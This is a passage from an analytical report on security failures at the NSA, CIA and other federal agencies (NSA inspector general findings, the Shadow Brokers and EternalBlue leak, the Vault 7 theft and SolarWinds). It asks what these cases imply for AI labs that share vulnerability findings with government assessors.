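Some of the weaknesses from 2016 turned up again. Defense One (2019) reported in July that a new review by the NSA's inspector general had found data centres and equipment rooms without proper two-person access controls, which the NSA had promised six years earlier. The review also found that staff were not properly scanning removable media for viruses, and that the security plans for each computer system were often inaccurate or incomplete.

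The NSA Office of the Inspector General's *Semi-Annual Report to Congress* for April to September 2019 gives a sense of how slowly the agency made repairs. At the end of September, the NSA had 513 open recommendations on security and other matters. It had missed its own deadline on 303 of them, down from 427 six months earlier, and 173 were more than a year late. The inspector general also found that the NSA's chief information officer lacked clearly defined authority. OPM's auditors had made a similar complaint a decade earlier.

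The same report found that, since 2012, NSA staff travelling to or from hostile areas had lost five firearms and temporarily mislaid seven more. The agency did not report the incidents as the rules required, and was slow to disclose them even to the inspector general's auditors.

By September 2025 the number of open recommendations had fallen to 258, about half the 2019 figure, according to the NSA Office of the Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2025). The oldest dated from March 2011, before Snowden had arrived in Hawaii. The report also summarises an audit of the agency's information security programme, which an outside accounting firm tested between October 2024 and May 2025. Under the federal scheme the firm used, a programme must score at least four out of five to count as effective, and the NSA's scored lower.

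The firm made 13 findings across five of the scheme's six areas: governance, identifying risks, protecting systems, detecting attacks and recovering from them. It made none in the sixth, responding to attacks. The familiar cause was that managers did not consistently apply or enforce their security policies. The scheme measures how well an agency manages its security, and an agency can score below four and still have strong defences, so the result does not mean that anyone broke in or that a spy could easily do so. Even so, twelve years after Snowden's disclosures, the NSA did not meet the government's standard for information security.

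Other recent findings are smaller. The NSA Office of the Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* for October 2024 to March 2025 describes staff using some electronic equipment in ways that broke the agency's information security procedures. In the following six months, the inspector general found that the NSA did not fully comply with the rules for marking classified documents. These markings show who may read a file, so a wrongly marked report on a lab could reach people who should not see it.

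Some evidence also favours the agency. It accepted every recommendation in the two reports covering October 2024 to September 2025, and the inspector general reported no interference. The inspector general's office also opened no investigations into leaks of classified information to the press in those twelve months. That is mildly reassuring, but it doesn't rule out that someone took secrets without publishing them, as Martin and Pho did.

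### What a lab would be trusting

A lab's list of weaknesses could easily have been among the files Snowden took. His programs collected whatever they could reach, so he did not need to know that a document existed. Before handing over such a list, a lab should ask which network it will be stored on, how many administrators can open it and whether any of them, acting alone, can copy it to a USB stick. The agency should be able to answer with current numbers, which it could not provide for its own privileged users in 2013.

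The slow repairs matter because the agency might still be fixing its own controls while it held the list of a lab's weaknesses. A lab can partly protect itself by fixing those weaknesses quickly, since an outdated list is worth much less to a thief. Some weaknesses, such as a building that is easy to eavesdrop on, take years to fix, and the lab should be most reluctant to let an agency store those.

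The case provides little evidence about whether the NSA can break into a lab's network. Snowden passed the entrance test for Tailored Access Operations after finding the questions and answers among the files he had taken, but this reflects on the agency's hiring and file security rather than on its hackers' skill. The House committee complained that the United States lost valuable sources of intelligence because of his disclosures, which suggests, if anything, that the NSA had been good at getting into other people's systems.

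## The Shadow Brokers and the NSA's lost hacking tools

Between August 2016 and April 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools that the NSA had built to break into foreign computers. North Korea and Russia then used one of them, EternalBlue, in attacks that disrupted hospitals and cost companies billions of dollars. This leak resembles the loss of a lab's list of weaknesses more closely than Snowden's does, because it exposed ways into other people's systems, and those people suffered much of the damage.

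### What the group released

On 13 August 2016 a new Twitter account announced an auction of hacking tools and posted a free sample. The account said the tools came from the "Equation Group", the name the Russian security company Kaspersky had given to the hackers of Tailored Access Operations, the NSA unit where Nghia Pho worked. The sample exploited flaws in network equipment from companies such as Cisco and Fortinet. Schneier (2016) noted in *Major NSA/Equation Group Leak* that unpublished documents from Snowden's collection proved the sample genuine. Cisco had fixed several of the flaws years earlier but found one it had not known about.

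The group did not get the price it wanted, according to the security company mnemonic. On 8 January 2017 it posted a listing of its files, which showed that it also had tools for attacking Windows. On 8 April it released the password to an archive of tools for Linux and similar systems that it had posted the year before. Six days later it published the Windows tools, including EternalBlue, along with what looked like NSA operators' notes.

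Officials broadly agreed that the Shadow Brokers' leak did more harm to American intelligence than Snowden had, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Security breach, spilled secrets have shaken NSA to its core*. Snowden's documents described what the NSA could do, while the Shadow Brokers released working code. The NSA had to replace much of its arsenal and cut back its operations in the meantime. The group also had information that was not in the tools. It publicly identified Jake Williams, a security consultant, as a former member of Tailored Access Operations and mentioned details of his secret operations.

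### Who took the tools

In November 2017, fifteen months into an investigation by the FBI and the NSA's counterintelligence staff, officials still did not know whether hackers had broken in, an insider had leaked the tools, or both. In May 2019, Thomas Rid, a cybersecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, complained in the NZ Herald that the government had refused to answer even the most basic questions.

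An early theory was that someone at the NSA had been careless. In Fortune's *Probe of Leaked U.S. NSA Hacking Tools Examines Operative’s ‘Mistake’* (2016), people with direct knowledge of the investigation said that an employee or contractor had left tools on a remote computer during an operation about three years earlier, and that Russian hackers had found them. The person admitted the mistake soon afterwards. None of the leaked files dates from after 2013, which fits this account. But the files include presentation slides and other material not needed for hacking, and the Shadow Brokers seem to have collected them at different times, so the tools left on that computer probably do not explain the whole leak.

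An insider could explain more of the leak, because the Shadow Brokers had complete tool kits, which someone might have carried out on a USB stick. Harold Martin, the contractor who hoarded NSA files at home, had much of the same material, but officials did not believe he had supplied it deliberately. They also considered whether someone had stolen it from him.

American officials strongly suspected Russia, mostly by inference. In September 2016 some of them argued that criminals would have sold the tools at once instead of revealing them, though the Shadow Brokers did try to sell them. In *Shadow Brokers Releases the Rest of Their NSA Hacking Tools*, Schneier (2017) repeated his earlier reasoning that someone had apparently stolen the tools in 2013, kept quiet for three years and then wanted the world to know. He thought only China or Russia would behave like that. His bet, a plausible one,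 was on Russia, which might have been warning the Obama administration not to punish it for hacking the Democratic Party.

When judging how well the NSA safeguards files, the lack of an explanation for how the tools got out matters more than the thief's nationality. In the cases described earlier, OPM and the NSA worked out how they had lost their files and could at least try to fix the cause. An agency that does not know how its tools got out cannot be sure it has closed the same route to a thief looking for a lab's files.

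### Why the NSA kept flaws secret

A *zero-day* is a software flaw that the maker does not yet know about and so has not fixed. Even customers who install every update are exposed to it. An *exploit* is a program or technique that takes advantage of a flaw. Once the maker issues a repair, or patch, the exploit stops working on computers that have the patch but still works on all the others.

The NSA's targets use much the same software as Americans. If the agency tells Microsoft about a flaw in Windows, Microsoft can protect its customers, but the NSA loses a way into foreign computers. US officials therefore weigh what they could learn by keeping a flaw secret against the harm if an adversary finds it too. NSA officials used the term "NOBUS", short for "nobody but us", for flaws they believed only their agency was skilled enough to exploit.

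The NSA says it has told the industry about more than 90 per cent of the flaws it has found, but it keeps the most valuable ones, which are likely to do the most damage if they leak. EternalBlue was one of these. Three former operators told the *New York Times*, in a report reprinted by the NZ Herald, that analysts had spent almost a year finding the flaw in Microsoft's software and writing code to exploit it. The agency used the result in many intelligence and counterterrorism missions. It kept the flaw secret for more than five years and, according to former employees, never seriously considered telling Microsoft.

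The NSA made a similar choice when it discovered that its operative had left tools exposed. According to Fortune, instead of warning the manufacturers, it adjusted its sensors to detect anyone else using the tools. It saw no foreign spies or criminals using them against American or allied targets, so it did not feel obliged to give an immediate warning. Staying silent let it keep using the tools. But a thief may keep a stolen tool for years, or use it where nobody is looking, so detecting no use was poor evidence that the tools were safe.

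### EternalBlue, from the warning to the attacks

According to the NZ Herald, the NSA knew about the breach and eventually warned Microsoft and other companies about a month before the group began releasing tools in 2017. That date must be approximate, since Microsoft needed time to write a patch. Microsoft cancelled its regular February updates and fixed the flaw behind EternalBlue on 14 March, a month before the exploit became public.

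Microsoft did not mention such a warning at the time. On 14 April it told reporters that only journalists had contacted it about the released material, according to Nextgov's *Microsoft says it's all patched up* (2017). Both accounts could be true if the NSA had reported the flaws without mentioning the Shadow Brokers.

The warning was valuable. Microsoft's *Protecting customers and evaluating risk* (2017) reviewed twelve of the released exploits. Existing updates already protected against nine of them, and the other three did not work on Windows versions still supported by the company. Without the March patch, EternalBlue would have been released before Windows users had a fix to install.

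The patch also came late, seven months after the first release had shown the NSA that somebody was publishing its tools. The agency may not have known at first which tools the group had, but the January listing should have removed most of the doubt more than two months before the patch.

On 12 May 2017 North Korean hackers released WannaCry, a ransomware program that used EternalBlue to spread. It locked computers' files and demanded payment to unlock them. WannaCry hit more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017), a report by Britain's public spending watchdog. On the evening of the release, a security researcher activated a "kill switch" in the program, which stopped it from locking more machines.

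The WannaCry attack disrupted at least 80 of the 236 National Health Service (NHS) trusts in England, which run hospitals and other services, although the NHS was not its target. It locked 34 of those trusts out of devices, and the other 46 had trouble for other reasons, such as shutting down their email as a precaution. WannaCry also infected 595 family doctors' practices. The NHS cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments, and five hospital trusts had to send some emergency patients elsewhere.

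Estimates of what WannaCry cost the NHS vary because nobody recorded the cost as it happened. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Securing cyber resilience in health and care* put it at £92 million, made up of £19 million in lost care and £73 million in computer support. The £19 million assumes that the attack disrupted one per cent of all NHS care for a week, and the department warned that both figures were approximate. *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* (Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues, 2019) used hospital records instead. It found that infected trusts admitted about 6 per cent fewer patients than expected that week, and valued the lost activity at £5.9 million. This estimate is lower partly because it leaves out family doctors and computer repairs. The study found no rise in deaths in emergency departments, but called this a crude measure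 of harm to patients.

In June 2017 Russia used EternalBlue in NotPetya, an attack on Ukraine that spread to international companies doing business there. It cost FedEx more than $400 million and the drug maker Merck $670 million. WannaCry and NotPetya each caused billions of dollars of damage in total, according to Axios' *China-linked group used NSA hacking tools before they leaked* (2019).

Michael Rogers, who ran the NSA during the leak, suggested in 2019 that the agency should not take the blame. He asked whether Toyota would be responsible if someone fixed a bomb to one of its pickup trucks and drove it into a crowd. Tom Burt, a Microsoft vice-president, replied that governments build exploits as weapons or spying tools, so a thief doesn't have to add anything: "It's already a bomb." Burt's argument is stronger, because leaving the flaw open was safe only while the NSA could keep it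 secret, whereas Toyota doesn't have to keep its trucks secret to protect the public. North Korea and Russia are still responsible for how they exploited the flaw.

### Other states had NSA tools before the leak

Other outsiders got hold of the NSA's methods before the Shadow Brokers did. Two security companies have found that other groups were using versions of the agency's tools before the public could download them.

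Symantec's *Buckeye* describes the Buckeye hacking group, which CERT-EU (2019), the European Union's computer emergency team, identifies as Chinese. On 31 March 2016 the group attacked a target in Hong Kong and, an hour later, an educational institution in Belgium. In these attacks it installed a version of DoublePulsar, an NSA back door that the Shadow Brokers did not publish until April 2017.

Symantec inferred from the dates and the code that Buckeye had not got DoublePulsar from the Shadow Brokers. Buckeye's version differed from the published one and seemed to be newer. It supported later versions of Windows and had an extra layer of disguise, which the original developers may have written. Buckeye also never used the NSA's program for managing its tools, so it probably had only a few of them. Symantec does not know how Buckeye got them, but it finds the evidence most consistent with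 Buckeye recording an NSA attack as it passed over a network and rebuilding the tools from the recording. There is less evidence for the two other explanations it considers, that Buckeye got into a poorly protected NSA server or that a disloyal insider leaked the tools.

The second case involves APT31, a Chinese group that had been exploiting a Windows flaw Microsoft fixed in March 2017. The American arms maker Lockheed Martin had reported the exploit, which suggests that the group had used it against an American target. In *The Story of Jian*, Itkin and Cohen (2021) examined the exploit for the security company Check Point and found that it contained a distinctive table of settings. They searched for other programs with the same table and found NSA tools from 2013 among the files that the Shadow Brokers had leaked.

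Two teams can discover the same flaw independently, so Itkin and Cohen looked for similarities that the flaw could not explain. Both exploits gave a window the same arbitrary name, used the same meaningless pair of characters as a label, and arranged their data in memory almost identically. Either one had to be a copy of the other, or both had to be copies of an unknown third program, for which Itkin and Cohen found no evidence.

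Leftover details in the Chinese version showed that APT31 had copied the NSA's exploit. The Chinese version contained code for Windows 2000, which never had the flaw. The NSA had a reason to write that code, because it shared parts between this exploit and another that worked on Windows 2000, but APT31 had no known use for it. The window name had also appeared in NSA exploits since 2008. A date inside the Chinese program points to October 2014. Such dates can be faked, but Microsoft had patched the flaw a month before the Shadow Brokers published the NSA's version, so APT31 could not have copied the exploit from the public release.

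APT31 had copied both the 32-bit and 64-bit versions of the exploit, which convinced Itkin and Cohen that the group had the NSA's actual files and not just a recording of an attack. They suggest three ways APT31 could have got the files: the NSA might have used the exploit against a Chinese target that captured it, the NSA might have used it on someone else's network that APT31 was also watching, or APT31 might have broken into the NSA's attack infrastructure.

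Only a break-in of that kind or a leak by an insider would be a failure of safekeeping in the usual sense, because a spy agency always risks revealing a tool to the victim when it uses it. These findings are therefore weaker evidence than the Shadow Brokers leak that the NSA guarded its tools poorly, but stronger evidence that it was too confident that nobody else could exploit the flaws it kept secret.

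Tests of AI labs carry a similar risk. If a foreign service is already inside a lab's network, it could record the tools that an NSA red team uses there. The agency would have good reason to withhold its best tools, but then the test would show how well the lab resists an attacker weaker than a leading intelligence service. Before trusting a good result, a lab should ask what the testers withheld.

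### What the tools show about the NSA's skill

The leak is impressive evidence of attack skill. Symantec counts the Equation Group among the most technically capable espionage groups. Hackers working for North Korea, Russia, Iran and China all used EternalBlue after it leaked, although some of them had considerable skills of their own. APT31 seems not to have fully understood the exploit it copied, since its version kept code that served no purpose and included a message that misidentified the type of flaw.

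The leaked tools support the claim that the NSA can attack as a leading state would, which a private tester may find hard to match. But the tools date from 2013 or earlier, and the leak itself drove some of the people with these skills out of the agency. Experienced hackers were leaving for private companies, where they could earn well over $100,000 a year, while young ones at the NSA were lucky to make $80,000. An AI lab may therefore be able to hire some of the same expertise from the private sector.

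The leak also shows that being skilled at hacking does little to help an agency keep its own tools secure. Mike McConnell, a former NSA director, said the government should have strengthened its defences significantly, and other veteran officials blamed years of focus on offence.

### How a lab's weaknesses compare with a zero-day

Suppose a red team reports that a forgotten server at an AI lab accepts an old password, and that an intruder could use it to reach the machines that store the weights. The report does no harm while only the lab and the assessor know what it says. But if a spy service steals it before the lab fixes the server, the service gets a way in without having to search. A secret zero-day is dangerous for the same reason. In both cases, the holder may not notice the theft, and someone else suffers the consequences. Assessors do face this risk. In 2024, hackers broke into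 a CISA system that held security assessments.

The main reply is that a lab can fix its weaknesses within weeks of hearing about them, which would make a stolen list outdated. The NSA kept flaws open on purpose, including the one behind EternalBlue, whereas an assessor and a lab both want them fixed. The damage would also be narrower, because a red team's report describes one company, while EternalBlue worked on computers all over the world. But a single break-in could be enough to copy the lab's weights, and no later repair would get them back.

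WannaCry also shows that people may be slow to install a fix that already exists. Hospitals had almost two months to install Microsoft's patch, and NHS Digital, the health service's technology body, sent critical alerts in March and April. Every NHS organisation that WannaCry infected was running unpatched or unsupported versions of Windows. Most of the infected devices ran Windows 7, for which the patch was available.

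NHS Digital had assessed the security of 88 trusts before the attack, and none had passed. Like OPM's inspector general, it had given correct warnings but had no power to enforce them. In *The need for urgent collective action to keep people safe online*, Microsoft acknowledged that updates can be a serious practical challenge for organisations with complicated systems.

An AI lab should be able to fix problems faster than a hospital trust because it has more engineers and no old medical scanners to keep running. But it might put off a repair that would interrupt a long training run. A lab that relies on quick repair for protection should check its records for how long it took to fix the problems that earlier testers found. If those repairs took six months, an assessor's copy of the list of problems stays dangerous for that long.

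In one situation, the NSA might not want a lab's weakness repaired. Labs run other companies' software, much of which foreign governments also use. An NSA team testing a lab might find a zero-day in one of these products. Telling the lab would protect the model weights, but the agency could lose a way into its targets. The NSA faced the same choice between disclosing a flaw and keeping its access with EternalBlue.

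After the leak, the government revised the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, which officials use to decide whether to disclose a flaw, so that it puts more weight on disclosure. In 2020 the NSA told Microsoft about a major Windows flaw within weeks of finding it, and an expert at the security company Recorded Future thought the new rules were the likely reason, according to Fox Business' *National Security Agency tips off Microsoft to major security flaw*. That is encouraging, but it is a single case, and officials can still keep a flaw secret. Before a test begins, a lab should get the agency's written agreement to report every weakness it finds, including those in other companies' software.

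## Vault 7 and the CIA's certified but unmonitored network

The CIA's hacking tools also leaked while the Shadow Brokers were still releasing the NSA's. On 7 March 2017 WikiLeaks, which publishes leaked documents, announced that it had files from the Center for Cyber Intelligence, the CIA unit that breaks into foreign computers. The files, which WikiLeaks called Vault 7, revealed how the CIA hacked Apple and Android phones and tried to turn internet-connected televisions into listening devices (Fortune, 2024). An employee had stolen the files almost a year earlier, and the CIA had not noticed.

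The CIA's *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017) called the Vault 7 theft the largest data loss in the agency's history. It also found that the stolen files came from a network that had passed its official security review. The CIA lost these files despite having a valid accreditation for the network, which OPM had lacked for some of its systems.

### How the files left the CIA

The fullest public account of the theft comes from prosecutors, in the Department of Justice's *Former CIA Officer Joshua Adam Schulte Sentenced To 40 Years In Prison*. Joshua Schulte wrote hacking tools for the CIA from 2012 to 2016 and for a time administered one of the servers. In March 2016, after he had a dispute with another developer, his managers moved him to a different branch. In April he used his administrator powers to regain control of a project he had lost in the move. The CIA noticed, warned him,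 and ordered that another division take over administrator privileges from all the developers.

This was a sensible response, but Schulte had already opened a secret administrator session on a server, and the session still worked. On 20 April, after his colleagues had left, he used it to restore his privileges, break into the backups and copy the unit's entire archive of development work. He then put the network back as it had been and deleted hundreds of log files. He sent the archive to WikiLeaks from his home computer and wiped the computer's drives on 5 May.

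The CIA had a clearer warning about Schulte than the NSA had about Snowden, whose downloads looked like ordinary work. Schulte's managers knew he had just misused his access. The task force concluded that the agency had failed to recognise warning signs or to act on them in a coordinated way. Medical staff, human resources, security, counterintelligence and line managers sometimes failed to combine what each knew.

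WikiLeaks published the material in 26 instalments between March and November 2017. A CIA developer who testified as Jeremy Weber described the first day at Schulte's 2022 retrial (*United States of America v. Joshua Adam Schulte*, U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York). His managers called him into the office and showed him a printout of the leak. The developers had to stop using their computers that day, and the FBI later took all the equipment attached to the network. The unit labelled everything Weber's branch had written as no longer usable. The developers rewrote some tools, but others were permanently lost. Past operations were also at risk, because a target who found one of the tools on a computer might now be able to trace it to the CIA.

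### Why nobody knows how much he took

The task force estimated that the thief took between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes of data, equivalent to 11.6 million to 2.2 billion pages in Microsoft Word.

The range is so wide because the CIA kept poor records of activity on the developers' network, DevLAN. The network had no *user activity monitoring*, software that records what each user does so that theft can be noticed, and no reliable way to audit its servers. The task force had to make what it called "educated assumptions" about the size and even the date of the theft. Schulte's deletion of the logs must have made both harder to determine.

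The material WikiLeaks had published by October 2017 came from two parts of DevLAN: Stash, where developers stored source code, and Confluence, an internal website where they shared notes. The task force believed that WikiLeaks had everything in both, but was moderately confident that WikiLeaks did not have the "Gold" folder, which held the final versions of all the tools and their source code.

The task force gave three reasons for thinking that Gold had not been taken. Gold was better protected, it was harder to remove because it held several terabytes, and WikiLeaks had published code from Stash although Gold contained newer versions that were easier to exploit. The second reason is weak, since somebody who could remove 34 terabytes could also have removed Gold. The third is also weak evidence, because WikiLeaks said it had released only a small part of its archive. The better protection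 is the most convincing reason. If the task force was right, careful protection of one folder kept the most valuable files on a badly run network from being stolen, which suggests that an agency could keep a lab's list of weaknesses safer than its general record implies.

### The weaknesses in DevLAN

The developers shared administrator passwords. *CIA Dirty Laundry Aired* (Schneier, 2020) cites evidence from the first trial that the password for the machine holding the stolen tools was "123ABCdef", the one for the main DevLAN server was "mysweetsummer", and the team had posted both on its intranet. These passwords were easy to guess or look up, and sharing them made it hard to tell from the logs who did what. A former colleague's testimony, described in *What Is the Root User?* (emptywheel, 2020), indicated that Schulte himself had set up the shared administrator password. His colleagues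 still used it, and his managers allowed it to remain.

The CIA also had not *compartmented* most of the sensitive tools, meaning it had not limited access to each one to the people who needed it. Users could reach old data indefinitely. Removable media had no effective controls, nearly three years after Snowden had shown the government what an administrator could carry out. The task force admitted that the agency had been too slow to adopt safeguards it knew it needed after breaches elsewhere.

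Changing the passwords might not have stopped Schulte, who had his own administrator session. Stricter limits on who could open the backups would have been more useful. The task force thought that monitoring and proper server audits could have deterred or detected the theft and "possibly prevented" it. That judgement seems fair, given that Schulte knew the network well and deleted logs. Monitoring and audits would at least have given the CIA a chance to discover the theft before WikiLeaks published the files.

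The unit had also failed to prepare "mitigation packages", plans for limiting the damage if outsiders got hold of a tool. An agency holding a red team's report on an AI lab would need a similar plan, setting out whom to call and which weaknesses the lab should fix first.

### The office network and the mission networks

The CIA knew how to monitor its staff. It was an early leader in securing its main office network, the "enterprise" network, which had the safeguards that DevLAN lacked. DevLAN was a "mission system", which an operational part of the agency ran for its own work. For years the CIA had let such systems develop outside the control of its central technology staff.

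The people who ran mission systems said they needed speed and special functions. The task force accepted that these needs were often valid, but the arrangement let system operators decide "how or if they will police themselves". The agency's security reviews and training for privileged users focused on the office network and left out privileged users on mission systems. Limited resources and what the task force called cultural resistance hindered attempts to extend monitoring. No single officer had the authority to ensure that every system was secure, so nobody was accountable when one was not. Auditors at OPM and the NSA had complained of similar gaps in authority.

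As a result, the CIA monitored its office network closely but barely monitored DevLAN, which held some of its most damaging secrets. The task force warned that if a foreign state had stolen the tools and kept quiet, "we might still be unaware of the loss", and that the same was true of the vast majority of data on the agency's mission systems.

AI researchers can argue, as the CIA's developers did, that they should be exempt from monitoring and access limits because these slow down their work. A lab may therefore guard its email better than the machines on which it trains models. An assessor from an agency that accepted this argument from its own developers might accept it too easily from a lab.

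### What the accreditation missed

DevLAN had passed certification and accreditation, the two steps of the government's security review. The task force agreed with the Center for Cyber Intelligence that the network met every agency requirement at the time of the breach.

Developers who ignored the rules were not solely to blame for the failure, because the rules did not require user activity monitoring on mission systems. Either the rules also allowed shared passwords and uncontrolled USB sticks, in which case the CIA set a poor standard, or the reviewers did not find them, in which case it could not tell a weak system from a strong one. Both are failures of judgement, the ability an assessor of AI labs would need most after the test is over.

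This makes Vault 7 stronger evidence of poor judgement than the OPM breach, even though OPM broke more rules. OPM's inspector general had identified its weaknesses but lacked the power to make it act. At the CIA, the official review approved a dangerous network. A lab with DevLAN's controls would not reach even level 3 on Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' scale, because that level calls for monitoring staff behaviour.

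This case has limits as evidence about the CIA's ability to assess others' security. The agency was reviewing itself, and the unit was under pressure to deliver tools for urgent operations, so there was more reason to be lenient than there would be with an outside company. DevLAN's isolation may also have made it look safer than it was. Prosecutors described the servers as offline, according to Courthouse News, which helps against foreign hackers but not against an employee inside the building. The safeguards on the office network show that the agency understood what good security required, but it exempted the systems that needed it most.

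The case is therefore only moderate evidence that the CIA would misjudge a lab's defences, but much stronger evidence that accreditation does not ensure that a network is secure. An agency may assure a lab that the results of its security tests will be stored on an accredited network, but DevLAN was accredited too. The lab would learn more by asking whether the network logs who opens each file and whether anyone reviews those logs.

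### A frank report that stayed secret

The task force was unusually honest. It called day-to-day security "woefully lax" and described a culture that too often put creativity and collaboration ahead of security. It blamed the agency as a whole rather than one bad employee, and said blaming the unit's current managers would be unfair because most of them had arrived after the theft. By describing its own failures this plainly, the CIA showed some of the candour an assessor needs, and more than the NSA, which reported security measures as complete without reliable numbers.

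But the CIA wrote the report for internal use and classified it top secret. The public saw part of it only because prosecutors charged Schulte. A judge read the whole report and decided which portions the defence should receive, according to prosecutors at the retrial. Senator Ron Wyden, a member of the Senate Intelligence Committee, obtained the redacted excerpt from the Justice Department after it became evidence at the first trial in early 2020, according to his office in *Wyden Questions Intelligence Community Cybersecurity Following Damning CIA Report*. He released it that June, 32 months after the task force finished. Several pages were still missing or blacked out, according to the *Washington Post* account that Schneier quotes in *Theft of CIA's "Vault Seven" Hacking Tools*.

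The CIA had good reason to keep some of this secret in 2017, since the report described weaknesses in systems that were still running, but that does not explain why it published nothing. The passages that came out in 2020 include the main findings, which the government evidently thought it could release. A lab cannot count on a trial and a persistent senator to reveal how an agency lost its files, so it would need the agency to promise in writing to notify it promptly.

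Even a sincere promise to disclose breaches would have been useless in the case of DevLAN, because the CIA did not notice the theft for eleven months and could not have reported it during that time.

### Schulte's trials and sentence

Three juries convicted Schulte of different offences between 2020 and 2023. In March 2020 the first found him guilty of contempt of court and lying to the FBI but could not agree on the main charges. He represented himself at a retrial in 2022 and told the jury that prosecutors had no hard forensic evidence that he was responsible, and that the logs from his work computer recorded no external device that could have copied the files. The jury convicted him in July on eight counts, covering the theft, the leak and his later disclosures from jail. In September 2023 a third jury convicted him of child pornography offences, based on material the FBI had found on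 his home computer.

The lack of monitoring probably made the theft harder to prove, and shared passwords gave the defence an obvious argument that somebody else could have done it. An insider accused of theft at an AI lab or on an assessment team could make the same argument if several people used one account.

Schulte kept leaking after his arrest. He used smuggled phones in jail to email a reporter classified details about the development network and the size of some CIA hacking groups. He also tried to send material to WikiLeaks that prosecutors had given him for his defence.

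On 1 February 2024 Judge Jesse Furman sentenced Joshua Schulte to 40 years in prison, mostly for the leak. RCFP's *A record sentence in the ‘Vault 7’ leak case* described it as the longest sentence to date for disclosing national defence information, excluding cases of traditional spying for a foreign state. The Department of Justice said the theft had cost the CIA hundreds of millions of dollars and put its staff and sources at risk. Furman said "we will likely never know the full extent of the damage", but he had no doubt that it was massive.

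### Exemption from civilian security directives

Wyden thought the law was partly to blame. In 2014 Congress gave the Department of Homeland Security the power to order federal agencies to adopt particular security measures, but it exempted the intelligence agencies. FCW's *Lax cybersecurity at CIA unit led to Vault 7 leaks* traces the exemption to the Federal Information Security Modernization Act. In a letter of 16 June 2020 to John Ratcliffe, the director of national intelligence, Wyden called the exemption a mistake and wrote that Congress had expected these agencies to "go above and beyond" what the rest of the government did.

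Wyden's letter listed measures that the agencies had still not adopted, according to Nextgov's *CIA Report Prompts Call for DHS Cyber Authority Over Intelligence Agencies* (2020). One was DMARC, a standard that helps block emails forged to look as if they came from an agency. A 2017 directive had required it, and nearly 80 per cent of government domains used it. Wyden's staff checked with public tools and found it missing at the CIA, ODNI and the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs spy satellites. The agencies had also not required a second proof of identity to change the records that direct people to their websites. Wyden asked when the intelligence agencies' top-secret network would require one at login, and whether Ratcliffe would carry out 22 outstanding recommendations from the intelligence community's inspector general. Wyden wanted an unclassified answer by 17 July.

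None of the directives Wyden named would have stopped Schulte, who did not need a forged email or a hijacked web address. Binding rules also do not guarantee good security, since OPM broke the ones it had. Wyden's better argument is that rules set from outside let other people check compliance. His staff could test for DMARC because the requirement was public and the same for everyone, whereas only the CIA could say what DevLAN had to do to pass. The exemption also covers the NSA, so a lab that gives the agency sensitive material cannot assume that the civilian directives apply to the systems that end up holding it.

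### What the CIA has repaired

DevLAN no longer exists. The task force recommended tighter rules for zero-day exploits and hacking tools, including separate systems for different tools and teams and strict limits on who may see them. It also wrote that mission systems had not required monitoring "at that time", which may mean that the CIA had begun to change the rule by October 2017. Most of the other recommendations are blacked out, and the CIA has said little publicly about which it carried out. An intrusion at the agency in 2026 is a reason not to assume that any changes solved the problem. Outsiders can follow the NSA's slow repairs in its inspector general's published reports, but they have no comparable account of whether the CIA now monitors its mission systems.

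## SolarWinds and the federal agencies that missed it

Like the CIA, other federal agencies overlooked a theft for months. In 2020 Russian spies worked inside at least nine of them after getting in through a software update from SolarWinds, a Texas company. None of the government's defences detected the intrusion. The government learned of it from FireEye, a private security firm that was investigating a breach of its own network.

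### A tampered update

In a *supply-chain compromise*, an attacker breaks into a supplier to reach its customers. The customers then install the attacker's code themselves because it comes from a company they trust. SolarWinds was a tempting target. Many federal agencies used its main product, Orion, to monitor their networks and manage the equipment on them, so anyone who controlled Orion would be well placed to reach the rest of an agency's network.

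The hackers entered SolarWinds' network as early as January 2019, according to GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2022). GAO's earlier *SolarWinds Cyberattack Demands Significant Federal and Private-Sector Response (infographic)* (2021) put the start in September 2019 and reported that the hackers first inserted test code into Orion as a trial. From February 2020, they hid a back door in a file that SolarWinds later unknowingly sent to nearly 18,000 customers in its updates.

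The hackers used the back door on only a small number of valuable customers. They broke into nine federal agencies and about 100 companies, The Washington Times (2021) reported. Insurance Journal's *SEC Sues SolarWinds for Concealing Risks Before Massive Hack* (2023) lists the departments of State, the Treasury, Commerce, Energy and Homeland Security among the victims. Homeland Security was in charge of watching over the other departments' networks. In April 2021 the American and British governments attributed the operation to Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service, the SVR, according to MITRE's *SolarWinds Compromise* (2023).

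CISA (2021) told Senator Ron Wyden in a letter that once the hackers were inside a network, they abused the systems that check who a user is, which let them read email and other data, including data in Microsoft's cloud. CISA thought they mainly wanted sensitive but unclassified communications and openings for further attacks on suppliers.

That second aim gives AI labs a reason to be careful about what they install. An assessor whose testing or monitoring software runs in several labs is a supplier to all of them, and a spy service that broke into the assessor might reach all those labs at once.

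### What EINSTEIN could not see

CISA, which is part of Homeland Security, watched the traffic between civilian agencies and the internet with a system of sensors called EINSTEIN. (The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies do not use it, so its failure says little about how well the NSA guards its own networks.) CISA's *EINSTEIN* compares the system to the protections around a government building:

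- EINSTEIN 1, from 2003, is like a camera at the entrance. It records the cars that come and go and picks up unusual changes in their number.
- EINSTEIN 2, from 2008, checks the cars against a watch list and sounds an alarm, but lets them through.
- EINSTEIN 3 Accelerated was like a guard post on the road to several buildings. It used a watch list that drew on classified information, and it turned the listed cars away.

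A watch list helps only against an attacker somebody has already reported. The SolarWinds back door was new, so it was on no list, and it contacted its controllers through a web address that defenders did not yet know was malicious. Encryption also hid most of the traffic from the sensors. Brandon Wales, CISA's acting director, told senators that more than 90 per cent of it was encrypted, CyberScoop reported. And because the sensors were at the edge of each network, they could not follow a hacker who was already inside.

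CISA told Wyden that EINSTEIN was "not designed to detect an unknown threat like the SolarWinds attack". This is true, but the system had cost $6 billion, according to CyberScoop, and the government had known about the weakness for years. The same sensors had missed the OPM hackers for the same reason. By the end of 2018 CISA was working on a way to spot malicious traffic that matched no known pattern. When it wrote to Wyden, it had such a tool running at two internet providers, though it described the tool as limited.

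Wales's better defence was that no intrusion detection system anywhere had caught the attack. Commercial products that looked for odd behaviour instead of known patterns had also missed it, at both companies and agencies. It would be unfair to fault CISA's sensors for missing an attack that every competing product also missed.

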